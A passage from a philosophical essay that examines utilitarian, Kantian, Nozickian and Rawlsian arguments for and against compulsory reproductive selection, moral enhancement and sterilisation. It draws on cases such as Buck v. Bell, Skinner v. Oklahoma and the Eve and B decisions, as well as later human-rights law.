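In *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, Sparrow (2011) argues that this respect for freedom does not fit the consequentialism behind it. If parents ought to have the child with the best prospects, then those who fail to do so act wrongly, and other people should at least criticise them in private, and also in public unless that would backfire. On a consequentialist theory, duties come from the power to improve outcomes, so anyone who can influence other parents' choices should help to do so. Governments can also influence parents through advertising and payments. Sparrow concludes that Savulescu and Harris ought to be campaigning for a national "better babies" programme and a revival of the old eugenics societies.

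His argument about force rests on the consequentialist view that rights matter only as far as they promote well-being. He accepts that the interests behind reproductive freedom are important and that past attempts to override them were disastrous. But he argues that the harm depends on the kind of coercion, which can be quite subtle, and the benefit depends on the trait selected. A large enough benefit will sometimes outweigh the harm of mild pressure.

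Savulescu and Harris can answer that selection harms nobody, so the state has no harm to prevent. Sparrow replies that people don't accept this answer about pollution. Environmental policies also change who is born, by changing how people live and when they conceive, yet governments fine and even jail polluters partly for the sake of future generations. He argues that if the welfare of people who do not yet exist can justify jailing a polluter, it can also justify some pressure on parents.

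He also argues that the decision affects people other than the child. In a country with a welfare state, parents who choose a child with lower expected well-being impose a cost on taxpayers. Inequality may damage everyone's health, and people shut out of opportunities may turn to crime. Some genes might also give partial protection against a dangerous infection. A child with these genes would still be at risk from unprotected children whose parents had refused selection. If selecting for the genes were cheap, a law requiring it would resemble compulsory vaccination.

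A libertarian might prefer to abolish the taxes. Sparrow points out that the child did not choose her genes, so cutting off her support would punish her for her parents' decision. And few consequentialists could accept a state that refused to help people in need. Another response would be to hold that the welfare of existing people always comes before that of future people. But then procreative beneficence would never require parents to select against their own wishes, which is when the principle would matter.

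Sparrow says he has not shown that any particular form of coercion is justified. He concludes that, under these theories, reproductive freedom depends on a calculation about consequences.

That conclusion seems right, although his examples differ in strength. The infection case does not depend on consequentialism, since Mill's principle allows the state to prevent people from endangering others, and many defenders of rights accept compulsory vaccination. The tax case is more revealing, because its reasoning could count almost any child with below-average earnings as a harm to the public. A utilitarian can partly answer this, since on the total view the child's own happiness also counts and will usually far outweigh the taxes. But this answer does not help parents who could have had a happier child who also cost the public less.

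### The bigotry of the times

Sparrow also objects to the kind of child parents would have to choose. Children with the dominant group's skin colour can expect easier lives in a racist society, as can boys in a sexist one. So he thinks parents in much of Europe, North America and Australia would have a duty to choose tall white boys, probably with blond hair and blue eyes, who would look much like the ideal of earlier eugenicists.

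Savulescu answers that people should respond to injustice by changing society. Sparrow replies that a couple who follow this advice give up some of their child's well-being for a social goal, which is what the old eugenicists asked people to do. Sparrow is right about the couple, who cannot end racism in time to help their child. But a government that encouraged the selection of white children would insult and endanger millions of living people, and it could do far more for well-being by reducing racism. So a utilitarian has a good reason not to turn this supposed duty of parents into policy.

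### Can Savulescu and Kahane escape?

Savulescu and Kahane's best reply is in their 2009 article, which came out after Sparrow had submitted his. They accept that procreative beneficence tells parents to aim for the best but deny that it rests on consequentialism. Someone who believes in rights can accept it as one moral reason among others. In their 2016 chapter, they list reproductive liberty and distributive justice among the competing reasons, and argue that reasons to benefit particular people are stronger than reasons to make the world better in general. A woman's interest in avoiding unwanted surgery would therefore count for more than an equal gain from having a different child.

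Sparrow finds this unconvincing. He says that duty-based theories typically set standards to meet rather than goods to maximise, and that virtue theorists are notoriously hostile to the idea that more is always better. He overstates the conflict. W. D. Ross, a leading twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, held that people have a duty to produce as much good as they can, but that duties to keep promises and avoid injuring others often override it. A follower of Ross could think that a couple ought to choose Ben but that the state may not force them to.

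The reply therefore successfully defends procreative beneficence, but it does so by basing reproductive freedom on something other than that principle. Utilitarians cannot use this reply, because they can appeal only to well-being. Giving extra weight to the well-being of existing people would make compulsion harder for utilitarians to justify, but a large enough benefit could still justify it.

### Children for the benefit of others

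A utilitarian has no reason to consider only the future child. Sparrow (2016), in *Human enhancement for whom?*, treats whose interests count as the central question in the debate. Jakob Elster has argued that the case for procreative beneficence supports equally well a wider principle that couples should select the child who will add the most value to the world as a whole. *Great minds think different*, an article on gene editing, pairs procreative beneficence with Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder's related principle of procreative altruism, which favours the child who will do the most for the well-being of others.

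These principles can conflict with the child's interests. A couple might have to choose between an embryo that would become a contented gardener and one that would become an anxious scientist who develops a vaccine. Procreative beneficence favours the gardener, whereas Elster's wider principle favours the scientist by an enormous margin. Parents can rarely predict such outcomes, which limits the example's practical importance. But a government choosing for many couples could work with averages, so the wider principle would be more useful to it than to any one couple.

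Harris seems to have moved in this direction under pressure. Sparrow argued that, on Harris's account, parents should always choose girls because women live several years longer than men. Harris replied that an all-female world would be bad for society and for the species. Sparrow (2011) responds in *Fear of a Female Planet* that this confuses parents with policymakers, since one couple's choice has almost no effect on the balance of the sexes. He also thinks Harris's reply brings social usefulness back into the argument. He imagines a policy of creating some people whose lives are barely worth living so that everyone else, seeing how lucky they are, enjoys life more. Sparrow calls this eugenic social engineering "in its most repugnant form", even though, if the effect were large enough, both total and average well-being would rise and the people at the bottom would still have lives worth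 living.

Utilitarians could reject the policy as unrealistic, since few people enjoy seeing others do badly as much as the example requires. They could also argue that the state would do more good by spending the same money on improving the lives of those who do badly. But they could not reject the policy simply because it treats some people as a means to other people's happiness.

### Does cognitive diversity benefit everyone?

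Other people's interests can also count against selection. In *Selecting against disability*, Gyngell and Douglas argue that everyone gains from living among people who think in different ways. They cite research in which mixed groups solved problems better than uniform ones. They also cite a project funded by American intelligence officials, in which a crowd's combined forecasts were about 30 per cent more accurate than those of foreign policy experts. If parents all selected against the same conditions, society might become worse at foreseeing and preventing catastrophes.

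Gyngell and Douglas discuss Asperger's syndrome and dyslexia at length. People with Asperger's tend to do well at tasks that need close attention to detail, such as finding a shape hidden in a complicated pattern, and they seem to be over-represented among mathematics students at Cambridge. Dyslexic people do better than others on some tests of innovation and are over-represented among entrepreneurs.

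In their view, this creates a provisional case for the state to restrict selection against these conditions. They note that a government may stop someone from burying poison that will leak into a school's water in 120 years, even though none of the victims is alive yet. Their case would not justify banning treatment, because that would make an existing child worse off, whereas restricting selection only changes which child parents have.

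The evidence for such a restriction is currently weak. A team of people with different skills may do better than a uniform one even if no member has a diagnosis, and Gyngell and Douglas acknowledge that little research has tested whether teams with dyslexic members outperform others. A condition would also become rare only if very large numbers of parents selected against it. The argument is stronger against a compulsory programme, since a state that imposed one list of unwanted traits on everybody could eliminate a kind of mind much faster than parents choosing individually would.

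Opponents of compulsion also cannot safely rely on appeals to diversity. Symons (2015), in *The Bioethics of Genetic Diversity*, reports that Sparrow has asked whether such arguments have authoritarian implications. If society's need for dyslexic people is a reason to stop parents from selecting against dyslexia, it could also be a reason to make some parents select for it.

### Compulsory moral enhancement

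The same reasoning has led some philosophers to defend compulsion outside reproduction. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Savulescu argued that scientific advances were making it easier for a few malicious people to kill millions. They proposed research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic or more just. If safe and effective methods were found, they thought everyone should have to use them, much as children have to go to school, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer.

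In 2019, Parker Crutchfield argued that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, the state should give it to people without telling them. He reasoned that compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, and that a secret programme would interfere less with liberty and treat people more equally than an open one, which many would resist.

Harris supports most kinds of enhancement but objects to moral enhancement, arguing that a person who cannot choose to do wrong has lost something valuable. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson answer that moral enhancement can leave people autonomous, especially if they choose it and it weakens a desire that was controlling them. This answer does not cover compulsory treatment, still less secret treatment, but they add that enhancement could sometimes be justified even if it undermined autonomy.

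In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow questions whether anyone knows what moral enhancement would be. Drugs may make people friendlier or calmer, but calling that a moral improvement assumes a disputed view of what acting morally means. By the same standard, he says, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can make people more moral.

Utilitarians have their own reasons to reject Crutchfield's plan. If a drug made people trusting but less able to spot a dangerous government, nobody outside the programme would know what to look for. A secret on that scale would probably leak, and people would then have grounds to suspect every vaccine and water supply. Crutchfield also argues only that enhancement should be secret if it is compulsory, so anyone who finds secret enhancement unacceptable can take his argument as a reason to reject compulsory enhancement.

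Savulescu's position on moral enhancement supports Sparrow's reading of him. He thinks reproductive choices risk little harm to others and leaves them to parents, but he would accept compulsion where he thinks millions of lives are at stake. His objection to coercion therefore seems to depend on the size of the danger.

### Can utilitarians defend firm rights?

Many utilitarians think that people should not weigh consequences case by case. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted them. Indirect utilitarians keep well-being as the final standard but recommend living by firm principles, because people who calculate each time make mistakes and favour themselves. Mill defended liberty in this way, and the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare argued that only a being with perfect knowledge and no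 bias could safely do without such principles.

A utilitarian has a strong argument for a right against forced sterilisation. A rule that let officials sterilise people whenever the benefits outweighed the harms would, in practice, let them do it whenever they *believed* the benefits were greater. German courts ordered sterilisation in almost every case they heard, and Virginia's safeguards failed to protect Carrie Buck. A flat ban might occasionally prevent a beneficial operation, but it would prevent a far larger number of harmful ones. It would also spare everyone else the fear that officials might sterilise them.

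A rule against compulsion is harder for a utilitarian to defend in cases where compulsion would work. J. J. C. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism, said that following a rule even when it allows a harmful result was superstitious "rule worship". A rule utilitarian can answer that people need simple rules they can rely on. But some rules with exceptions are simple too. "No compulsion, except that clinics must not knowingly implant an embryo with Tay-Sachs disease" is short, easy to check and hard to extend to other cases. If this rule would produce more well-being than one without the exception, a rule utilitarian has to accept it.

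For Mill, the exceptions included some restrictions on marriage. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that the state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could support a family. He thought that having a child who lacked a fair prospect of a decent life wronged both the child and society.

So the defence is a strong argument against sterilisation, where no government has shown that it can confine the power to justified cases, and a weaker one against a narrow law about embryos. It also depends on how fallible officials are, so a utilitarian would have much less reason to keep the ban if tests were reliable, courts were honest and there was no prejudice.

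Even a utilitarian who looks mainly at collective benefits need not support compulsion. Johnson (2022), in *The Ethics of Human Genomic Enhancement*, proposes treating heritable gene editing as a public health measure. Policymakers would check whether an intervention benefits the population, whether the harms to individuals and groups are acceptable, and whether both are distributed fairly, and would then compare different ways of carrying it out. In a case study of editing that would protect people from infection, which is close to Sparrow's example, she tests a policy of incentives. A utilitarian can compare policies in this way without adopting the requirement of fair distribution, which goes beyond utilitarianism. If payments would persuade nearly everyone, the only argument left for compulsion would be the added benefit of including the few who still refused.

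### A utilitarian verdict on the historical programmes

The sterilisation programmes of the twentieth century failed badly by utilitarian standards, since they could not have achieved most of the benefits their defenders promised. On Haldane's figures for intellectual disability and schizophrenia, sterilising affected parents would have prevented the births of far more unaffected children than affected ones. A total utilitarian could not have approved of this even if every affected life had been worse than nonexistence, which is very unlikely.

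Compulsory sterilization caused large and certain harms. Some patients died from the operation, and survivors often lost the chance to have children they wanted and faced lasting stigma. Some people suffered these harms because of a wrong diagnosis, such as Carrie Buck, who showed no sign of a hereditary condition.

The programmes brought some benefits. Virginia saved money when it discharged sterilised women, who may also have been happier outside its institutions. But the state had locked them up in the first place, and it could have released them with contraception and some help. In Sweden, many of the mothers who were sterilised wanted no more children, and the operation probably improved their lives, but it did not need to be compulsory.

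The suffering of the people sterilised is one of the main reasons utilitarians condemn these programmes, along with the faulty genetics, and it would remain a reason if the genetics had been right. But utilitarians could not guarantee that it would always be decisive. If Carrie Buck had really carried a terrible hereditary disease, a utilitarian would have had to weigh the harms and benefits again, whereas defenders of individual rights think the state owed her protection whatever the result.

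## Do individual rights rule out compulsory selection?

Someone who believes in individual rights can condemn Virginia's sterilisation of Carrie Buck without consulting her school records. Philosophers have defended her claim to her own body in several ways, and courts and treaties have put versions of it into law. This claim is a powerful objection to compulsory sterilisation but a weaker one to some other kinds of compulsion, and a few writers have even used rights to argue for compulsion.

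### Kant on using people

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but not merely as a means, because the driver took the job for reasons of his own. On a common reading, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill has defended, we use people merely as means when we involve them in a scheme they could not agree to even in principle. Force and deception are the standard cases, because they leave a person no chance to agree or refuse. The Japanese doctors who told patients they were having a different operation are a clear example.

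The rule clearly applies to forced breeding, since a government that made gifted women bear children would be using their bodies for its own ends. It applies less clearly to sterilisation. Virginia had no use for Carrie Buck's fertility, and its aim would have been met just as well if she had never existed. The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished harming people because they are useful from harming them because they are in the way, and he thought the first was harder to justify. A defender of sterilisation could argue that the state uses nobody and only removes a danger.

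A Kantian can answer with the other half of the rule, which requires treating people as ends. Treating a woman as an end means recognising that she has purposes of her own, and for many people raising children is one of the most important. Kant also held that persons have dignity and so, unlike things with a price, cannot be replaced by something of equal value. Hoche ignored this difference when he added up the cost of asylum patients.

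### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known modern account of how rights work. Nozick distinguished goals from side constraints, which are limits on how people may be treated, even when breaking them would bring better results. If freedom from forced surgery were a goal, a government should minimise forced operations, and it might sterilise one woman to appease a mob that would otherwise sterilise five. If it is a side constraint, the government may not sterilise her, even if the mob then sterilises the five.

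It can seem irrational to forbid a forced surgery that would prevent more forced surgeries. Nozick replied that people lead separate lives and are not parts of a larger social being whose gains could make up for its losses. A patient accepts pain at the dentist because she will benefit later, but a woman whom the state sterilises for the good of others gets nothing that makes up for her loss.

That reply works well against Pearson and Hoche, but it doesn't quite explain the case of the mob, because the five women also lead separate lives and nobody would compensate them either. Frances Kamm offers another reason, arguing that people have a higher moral status if others may not sacrifice them, even to protect more people from the same treatment. The five women share that status even if the mob violates it. Utilitarians find this unconvincing, since the five would presumably prefer protection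 to status.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nozick's "genetic supermarket", a free market in which parents would choose their children's genes. It appealed to him because no central authority would decide what kinds of people there should be.

### Body and family

These arguments rely mainly on two rights. One protects a person's body from interference without consent, and the other protects the freedom to have children. Neither entitles anyone to a partner or to free fertility treatment. Some compulsory policies breach these rights much more severely than others.

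| Policy | Interferes with the body? | Stops people having children? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sterilisation | Yes | Usually for life |
| Contraceptive implant as a condition of probation | Yes, under threat | For a time |
| Ban on marriage between first cousins | No | No, though it discourages them from having children together |
| Embryo tests for couples already using IVF | No | No, though it limits which embryos they can use |
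| Compulsory IVF for everyone | Yes | Only those who refuse |

Rights theorists therefore have the weakest objection to the same Tay-Sachs law that utilitarians find easy to accept. The embryos are in a laboratory, and the couple can still have a child. They lose the freedom to leave a fatal disease to chance, which is hard to consider as important as freedom from forced surgery. People who believe that embryos have a right to life would object strongly, but they would object just as much if the couple chose the test themselves.

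### The Pope's objection

The most influential rights-like objection of the period was in Pope Pius XI's encyclical on marriage, *Casti Connubii* (1930). He wrote that "Public magistrates have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects", and that where there had been no crime, they could never damage a person's body, for eugenic or any other reasons. He accepted some eugenic aims. He approved of advising people on how to have healthy children, and thought it often right to dissuade people from marrying. But he considered the family "more sacred than the State", and held that a government that took away someone's fertility was claiming a power it had never had.

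This objection does not depend on genetics, so better science could not have answered it. American Catholics had already been making this argument for several years. Leon (2004) describes lay activists who worked to defeat sterilisation bills in state legislatures between *Buck v. Bell* and the encyclical.

The Pope's limit on state power differs from a modern liberal right in two ways. He did not rule out bodily harm as a grave punishment for crime, and Kant had likewise recommended castration for rapists. He also denied that individuals had power over their own bodies beyond the body's natural purposes, so a woman had no right to choose sterilisation, just as the state had no right to impose it. He based the limit on God's order for human life, so a reader who does not share that belief needs another reason to accept it, such as Kant's or Nozick's.

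### The rights in law

Jack Skinner stole some chickens in 1926 and later committed two armed robberies. Under a 1935 Oklahoma law, these three felonies made him a "habitual criminal" whom the state could sterilise, and the jury only had to decide whether a vasectomy would harm his general health. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), Justice William Douglas called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and sterilisation an irreparable injury. He warned that in "evil or reckless hands" the power to sterilise could make whole groups disappear.

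The ruling was much narrower than this language suggests. The judges struck the law down because it exempted embezzlers, so a stranger who repeatedly stole from a till could be sterilised but a clerk who took the same sums could not. Douglas declined to decide whether sterilisation was a cruel punishment. Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought the law's real fault was that it gave Skinner no chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. He wrote that, after a proper inquiry, a state could "undoubtedly" sterilise someone to prevent such tendencies from being inherited. Justice Robert Jackson came closest to a side constraint. He wrote that there were limits to the biological experiments a majority could carry out at the expense of a minority's dignity, but he did not say what they were.

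International law protects individual rights more firmly. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives adults the right to marry and found a family "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion", but it does not list disability. Sweden voted for the Declaration but continued to sterilise people for another quarter of a century.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, guarantees physical and mental integrity, requires free and informed consent in medicine, and prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". According to the official explanation, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 3*, this prohibition refers to organised programmes, such as campaigns of sterilisation, forced pregnancy or compulsory ethnic marriage. A couple's own decision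 to test and choose embryos is not such a programme.

### Is sterilisation like vaccination?

Holmes's comparison with compulsory vaccination is still the best argument that a state that respects rights could order sterilisation. Most people who believe in bodily rights accept some vaccine mandates, so they need to explain why the state may compel vaccination but not sterilisation.

| | Smallpox vaccination | Forced sterilisation |
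|---|---|---|
| Contagion | An infected person can infect strangers within days | Genes pass only to a person's own descendants |
| Permanence | The body keeps all its functions | Fertility usually ends for good |
| Bodily cost | A few small punctures and a slight risk of serious illness | Minor surgery for men, more invasive surgery for women |
| Who benefits | The person vaccinated and the people around them | Mostly taxpayers and later generations |

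The physical burden of the procedure is only a small part of the objection. A vasectomy is a short operation under local anaesthetic, and if it had no further effect, a state that could order an injection might be able to order a vasectomy too. Forcing one on someone is much worse because he permanently loses the ability to have children. Yet permanence doesn't fully explain the objection, because a contraceptive implant wears off, and forcing one on a healthy woman still seems very different from vaccinating her.

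An intervention can also be acceptable without benefiting the person who receives it. Many countries vaccinate boys against rubella, usually a mild illness in children, largely because it can leave a baby deaf, blind or with a damaged heart if the mother catches it in early pregnancy. This public programme aims to prevent disability at birth, and the boys get little from it. Few people object, because the vaccine protects babies who are going to be born anyway, and the boys can still become fathers.

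That leaves contagion as the most important difference. Someone who spreads smallpox makes another person worse off, and that person never agreed to the risk. A parent who passes on a gene does not make the child worse off in this way, because the child would otherwise not exist. The principle of protecting people from one another therefore supports compulsory vaccination but not compulsory sterilisation, which prevents some people from existing.

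### Do some people lack these rights?

The oldest way to reconcile rights with compulsion is to deny that everyone has them. Swedish and Japanese lawmakers treated people who could not consent as though they had no right to refuse. H. L. A. Hart's theory of rights might seem to support this position. He held that to have a right is to control another person's duty, by insisting on it or waiving it, and someone who cannot understand an operation has no such control. Joseph Raz held instead that people have a right when one of their interests is important enough to put others under a duty. On that view, a baby has a right not to be sterilised, even though it cannot refuse.

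Raz's theory fits this case better, but even Hart's would not imply that officials could do as they liked. Hart doubted that it was correct to say that babies have rights, but he thought that adults had duties not to mistreat them. The historical programmes also misjudged who could decide. Carrie Buck, for example, could have understood the operation if someone had explained it honestly.

Judges still have to decide whether people with severe intellectual disabilities may be sterilised. Two courts gave opposite answers within a year. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a mother's request to have her daughter, known as Eve, sterilised. The mother, who was nearly sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she would have to bring up the child herself. The court held that judges could never authorise sterilising such a person for reasons other than treatment. It reasoned that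 the intrusion was grave and the benefits doubtful, so nobody could safely conclude that the operation was for her good.

In 1987 Britain's House of Lords approved the sterilisation of a seventeen-year-old known as B, who did not understand the link between sex and pregnancy. The judges asked only what was best for her and said the case had nothing to do with eugenics. Lord Hailsham found the Canadian rule unconvincing and thought a right to reproduce was valuable only to someone who could make an informed choice about it, which B could not. Australia's High Court also allowed such operations in 1992, but only as a last resort and with a court's approval.

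The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006, is closer to the Canadian position. It recognises that disabled people have equal legal capacity, and it requires states to ensure that disabled people, including children, "retain their fertility on an equal basis with others". It also calls for safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the convention told Spain in 2011 to abolish sterilisation without the patient's own full and informed consent, according to the HHR Guide's *Table 7*. Spain removed the exception from its criminal code in 2020.

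Other countries have been slower to change. German law forbids the sterilisation of minors but allows it for adults who cannot consent, if it accords with their own wishes, a court approves and several other conditions are met. In 2022, the National Women's Law Center counted 31 US states whose laws allowed disabled people to be sterilised without their consent. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that Australia prohibit the operation unless the person's life was at risk or an adult had freely consented. The European Parliament wanted the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women to make forced sterilisation a crime, but governments left the offence out of the final text. As of 2026, the best-interests approach and the absolute ban each remain law in some countries.

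A best-interests test is not a eugenic policy, because the judge is supposed to consider only the patient. In practice it is difficult to keep other people's interests out, as the worries of Eve's mother show. An absolute ban avoids this problem, but it can also deny the person what they want. In 2013 an English judge approved a vasectomy for a man with a learning disability who already had a child and had consistently said he did not want another. He could not weigh the decision well enough to give valid consent, so an absolute ban would have refused him the operation to protect his rights. The convention's reference to a person's will and preferences seems a better guide. It would rule out sterilising anyone who resists, and any operation done for the convenience of carers, without ignoring a settled wish.

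### Harm to other people

Nearly all rights theorists accept that the state may restrict people who would otherwise harm others. Chief Justice Stone relied on this principle when he wrote of "socially injurious tendencies". On this argument, the state may restrict a man whose sons will probably be violent, because their future victims have rights too.

One difficulty is that the father injures nobody. If his son commits a robbery, the son is responsible, and the state can act against the son. Governments do not imprison people because they belong to a group with a high crime rate, and it would be stranger still to punish a man for crimes that someone not yet conceived might commit. Stone himself noted that no science had shown criminal tendencies to be generally inheritable.

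Financial harm is a more plausible basis for compulsion. Williams (2017), in *Harms to "Others" and the Selection Against Disability View*, finds it puzzling that people criticise smokers and dangerous sports for the costs they impose but treat procreation as exempt. She considers harms to the parents themselves, to the rest of the family and to fellow citizens who share limited resources. But Williams is asking whether parents might have a moral duty to avoid disability, not whether the state may force them to. Taxpayers lose some money when they contribute to someone's care. If that loss were the kind of harm that justifies forced surgery, the state could also operate on smokers, and it could override people's rights whenever respecting them cost it money.

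### The child's claim

Another argument appeals to the rights of the future child. Joel Feinberg proposed that children have "rights in trust", which adults must protect until the children can use them. Parents violate these rights if they close off important choices before the child can make them. Feinberg described these rights together as a right to an open future. This right explains why courts order life-saving treatment for children whose parents object on religious grounds, since a child who dies will never be able to accept or reject the religion.

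Dena Davis extended the idea to choices made before birth. She argued that choosing an embryo with a genetic disease over a healthy one violates the future child's rights in trust, and also thought it wrong to try to have a deaf child. In the best-known case, Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf American couple, used a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family. According to Williams, the strong public reaction led Britain in 2008 to ban clinics from selecting for disability.

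The non-identity problem seriously weakens the open-future argument. If parents deafened a hearing baby, they would close off choices that the baby would have had. But if the American couple had used a hearing donor, a different child would have had the more open future, not their deaf child. As Williams says, many philosophers now think that arguments from harm to the child can support selection only in the most severe cases.

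A defender of the right to an open future can reply that an act may violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. A man who, out of racial prejudice, stops a passenger from boarding a plane wrongs the passenger even if the plane then crashes. But the passenger has a complaint because he existed and had a ticket when the man turned him away. It is harder to see how a person could have had a right, before conception, to a different body. If she did have one, she might well waive it as an adult, because she is glad to be alive.

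Even a successful version of the argument would not support sterilisation, which gives a child no future at all. The parent's rights would also still matter. Fox (2007), in *Silver Spoons and Golden Genes*, quotes O'Neill's example of a woman who conceives while addicted to heroin. O'Neill says we regard this as a misfortune for both mother and child but do not forcibly prevent such conceptions, because that would violate basic liberties of the person.

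Ronald Green does not think parents must keep a child's future as open as possible. He compares parents to gardeners as well as guardians, and sees nothing wrong with choosing genes for athletic talent if the child can still choose how to live. Religion, music lessons and where a family lives all narrow a child's options, so a state that tried to keep every future open would have to supervise much more than genetics.

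### From compulsory schooling to compulsory genes

The child's claim is stronger if the policy improves a child who will exist anyway. *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics* (Fox, 2009) compares such improvements to basic education and health care, which liberal states force parents to provide because a child will need them whatever life she chooses. Fox argues that some inherited capacities, such as resistance to disease and general mental ability, are useful in the same way. He calls them "natural primary goods", adapting John Rawls's list of goods that everyone has reason to want. If a safe and effective genetic procedure could provide them, he argues, liberals would have the same reason to make it compulsory.

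Fox presents this conclusion as a reductio of liberal theory, an argument meant to refute the theory by showing that it leads to a result he finds unacceptable. In *Does Individuality Save Eugenics?* (2013), he repeats that he offered the analogy to expose "untenable implications". He also reports an objection from Teun Dekker, who thinks the argument should go further. On Dekker's view, a liberal may not let parents choose traits that suit only some ways of life, because that would impose the parents' ideals on the child.

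Liberals have two good replies. The first is that schools teach a child who already exists, whereas embryo selection, which is on Fox's list, replaces one possible child with another, so the argument covers gene therapy but not selection. The second is that treating a foetus or requiring IVF makes demands on a mother's body, which schooling does not. Neither reply applies to safe treatment of children after birth, but there the conclusion no longer looks absurd. If an infusion could save a baby from a fatal genetic disease, many liberals would want a court to order it over the parents' objections, as courts already do with blood transfusions. Compulsory improvements in intelligence are more disturbing, but a liberal can hesitate over their risks, or over who decides what counts as an improvement, without giving up compulsory schooling.

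Fowler's *In Defence of State Directed Enhancement* endorses much of what Fox considers a reductio. He limits his case to existing children, which avoids most of the non-identity problem. He proposes that the state fund some enhancements, ban others and make a few compulsory, as it does with schooling and inoculation.

Fowler's main opponent is Nicholas Agar, who would let parents choose so long as they do not reduce their child's "real freedom", meaning the range of lives open to the child. Fowler asks what baseline this reduction is measured from. Suppose that growing up in an Amish community without high school gives a child a freedom of 20, no education at all gives 10, and high school gives 30. Amish parents then reduce their children's freedom compared with high school, but increase it compared with no education. Agar condemns such parents for keeping their children out of high school,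 so he is using the higher baseline. Fowler argues that if enhancement became cheap, safe and normal, parents who refused it would be reducing their children's freedom by the same standard.

Sparrow warned that a state which promotes one view of human flourishing would resemble the old eugenics. Fowler answers with an imaginary country, Freedonia, whose former fascist rulers used compulsory schools to teach racism. He says its citizens would be silly to reject a liberal school system for that reason. He thinks what matters is what the state promotes, and he wants it to promote autonomy and tolerance. He insists that parents who refuse a compulsory enhancement keep important rights, and he rules out forced abortion.

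Freedonia shows that state involvement is not wrong in itself, but not that good values make compulsion safe. Sweden was a democracy with a generous welfare state when it sterilised thousands of people by force. A genetic mistake may also be permanent, whereas a school can correct a bad textbook and its former pupils can change their minds. Fowler's account of autonomy contains a tension too. He objects to parents who engineer a child's purposes because he thinks nobody else should decide them for her, but a state that altered her genes to make her more tolerant would come close to doing the same. Fowler could reply that tolerance is compatible with most ways of life, which is true, but someone else would still have chosen that value for her.

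### Habermas on designing people

Jürgen Habermas made this worry central to *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He argued that people can regard themselves as shaping their own lives, and as one another's equals, only if nobody else designed them. A teenager can argue with her parents about her upbringing and reject much of it, but she cannot argue with a genetic plan they settled before she could speak. They would have made a decision about her that she could never make about them. Habermas accepted genetic intervention to prevent extreme suffering, because we can presume that the child would agree.

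In *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, Fenton objects that Habermas relies on a clear line between what is natural and what people have made, which medicine has already blurred. Blackford, in *Fenton to Habermas and bio-cons*, thinks she demolishes the distinction. Their criticism weakens any claim that natural genes are special. But Habermas could drop that claim and argue that being subject to chance is different from being subject to another person's will. He faces a harder question about how much control parents would gain by choosing genes. If they choose genes for musical talent and their daughter prefers football, she can disappoint them just as easily as a child whose parents paid for piano lessons.

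Fowler lists Habermas among writers who would leave genetic decisions to parents, which is hard to reconcile with the argument of Habermas's book. His objection to designing people applies with more force to governments than to parents, because citizens in a democracy are supposed to control the state, and they would do so less convincingly if the state had designed their characters. But the objection concerns only people who have been designed, so it does not protect a woman whom the state has sterilised, and her protection has to come from her own rights.

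### Do rights give way in an emergency?

Few philosophers think that rights hold whatever the consequences. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Others hold that rights are binding until the stakes reach some threshold, above which consequences determine what is permissible. Such a theorist would forbid sterilising one person to save the state money, but might allow it to save a million lives.

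Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If a million lives are enough, it is hard to explain why 999,999 are not. Defenders usually reply that many limits are vague in this way, and that clear cases on either side are enough to guide action. A more practical danger is that officials will declare an emergency whenever it suits them. Holmes in effect declared one in *Buck v. Bell* without having to prove that it existed.

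Asking whether there is an emergency is a better response to compulsory selection than disputing the number. Emergencies justify drastic measures when harm is close and nothing milder will prevent it. Inherited conditions spread over generations, and sterilisation usually works just as slowly, so a government facing such a threat would have decades to offer tests, develop treatments and persuade people to use them. None of the governments that sterilised people faced a case in which that time had run out, though philosophers can invent one.

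## Would people choosing fair terms accept eugenic policy?

People who defend rights disagree about which rights exist and what justifies them. John Rawls tried to settle such disputes by asking what rules people would agree to if none of them could shape the rules in their own favour. His readers have drawn opposite conclusions about eugenics from this theory. It seems to protect someone like Carrie Buck, since nobody who might turn out to be "feebleminded" would want a law to sterilise the feebleminded. But Rawls also wrote that a just society should act against the spread of serious genetic defects.

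### The original position

In Rawls's imagined agreement, which he called the original position, the parties choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own class, race, wealth, religion, health or intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they do know general facts about biology, economics and psychology. They therefore know that some people inherit terrible diseases, but not whether they are among those people. The device is meant to show people what they are already committed to if they accept that the imagined situation is fair. It does not bind anyone, because the agreement never took place.

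Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, political rights and the integrity of the person. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, a condition called the difference principle. For example, surgeons may earn more than porters if lower pay for surgeons would leave the poorest people worse off. The first principle has priority, so a society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains.

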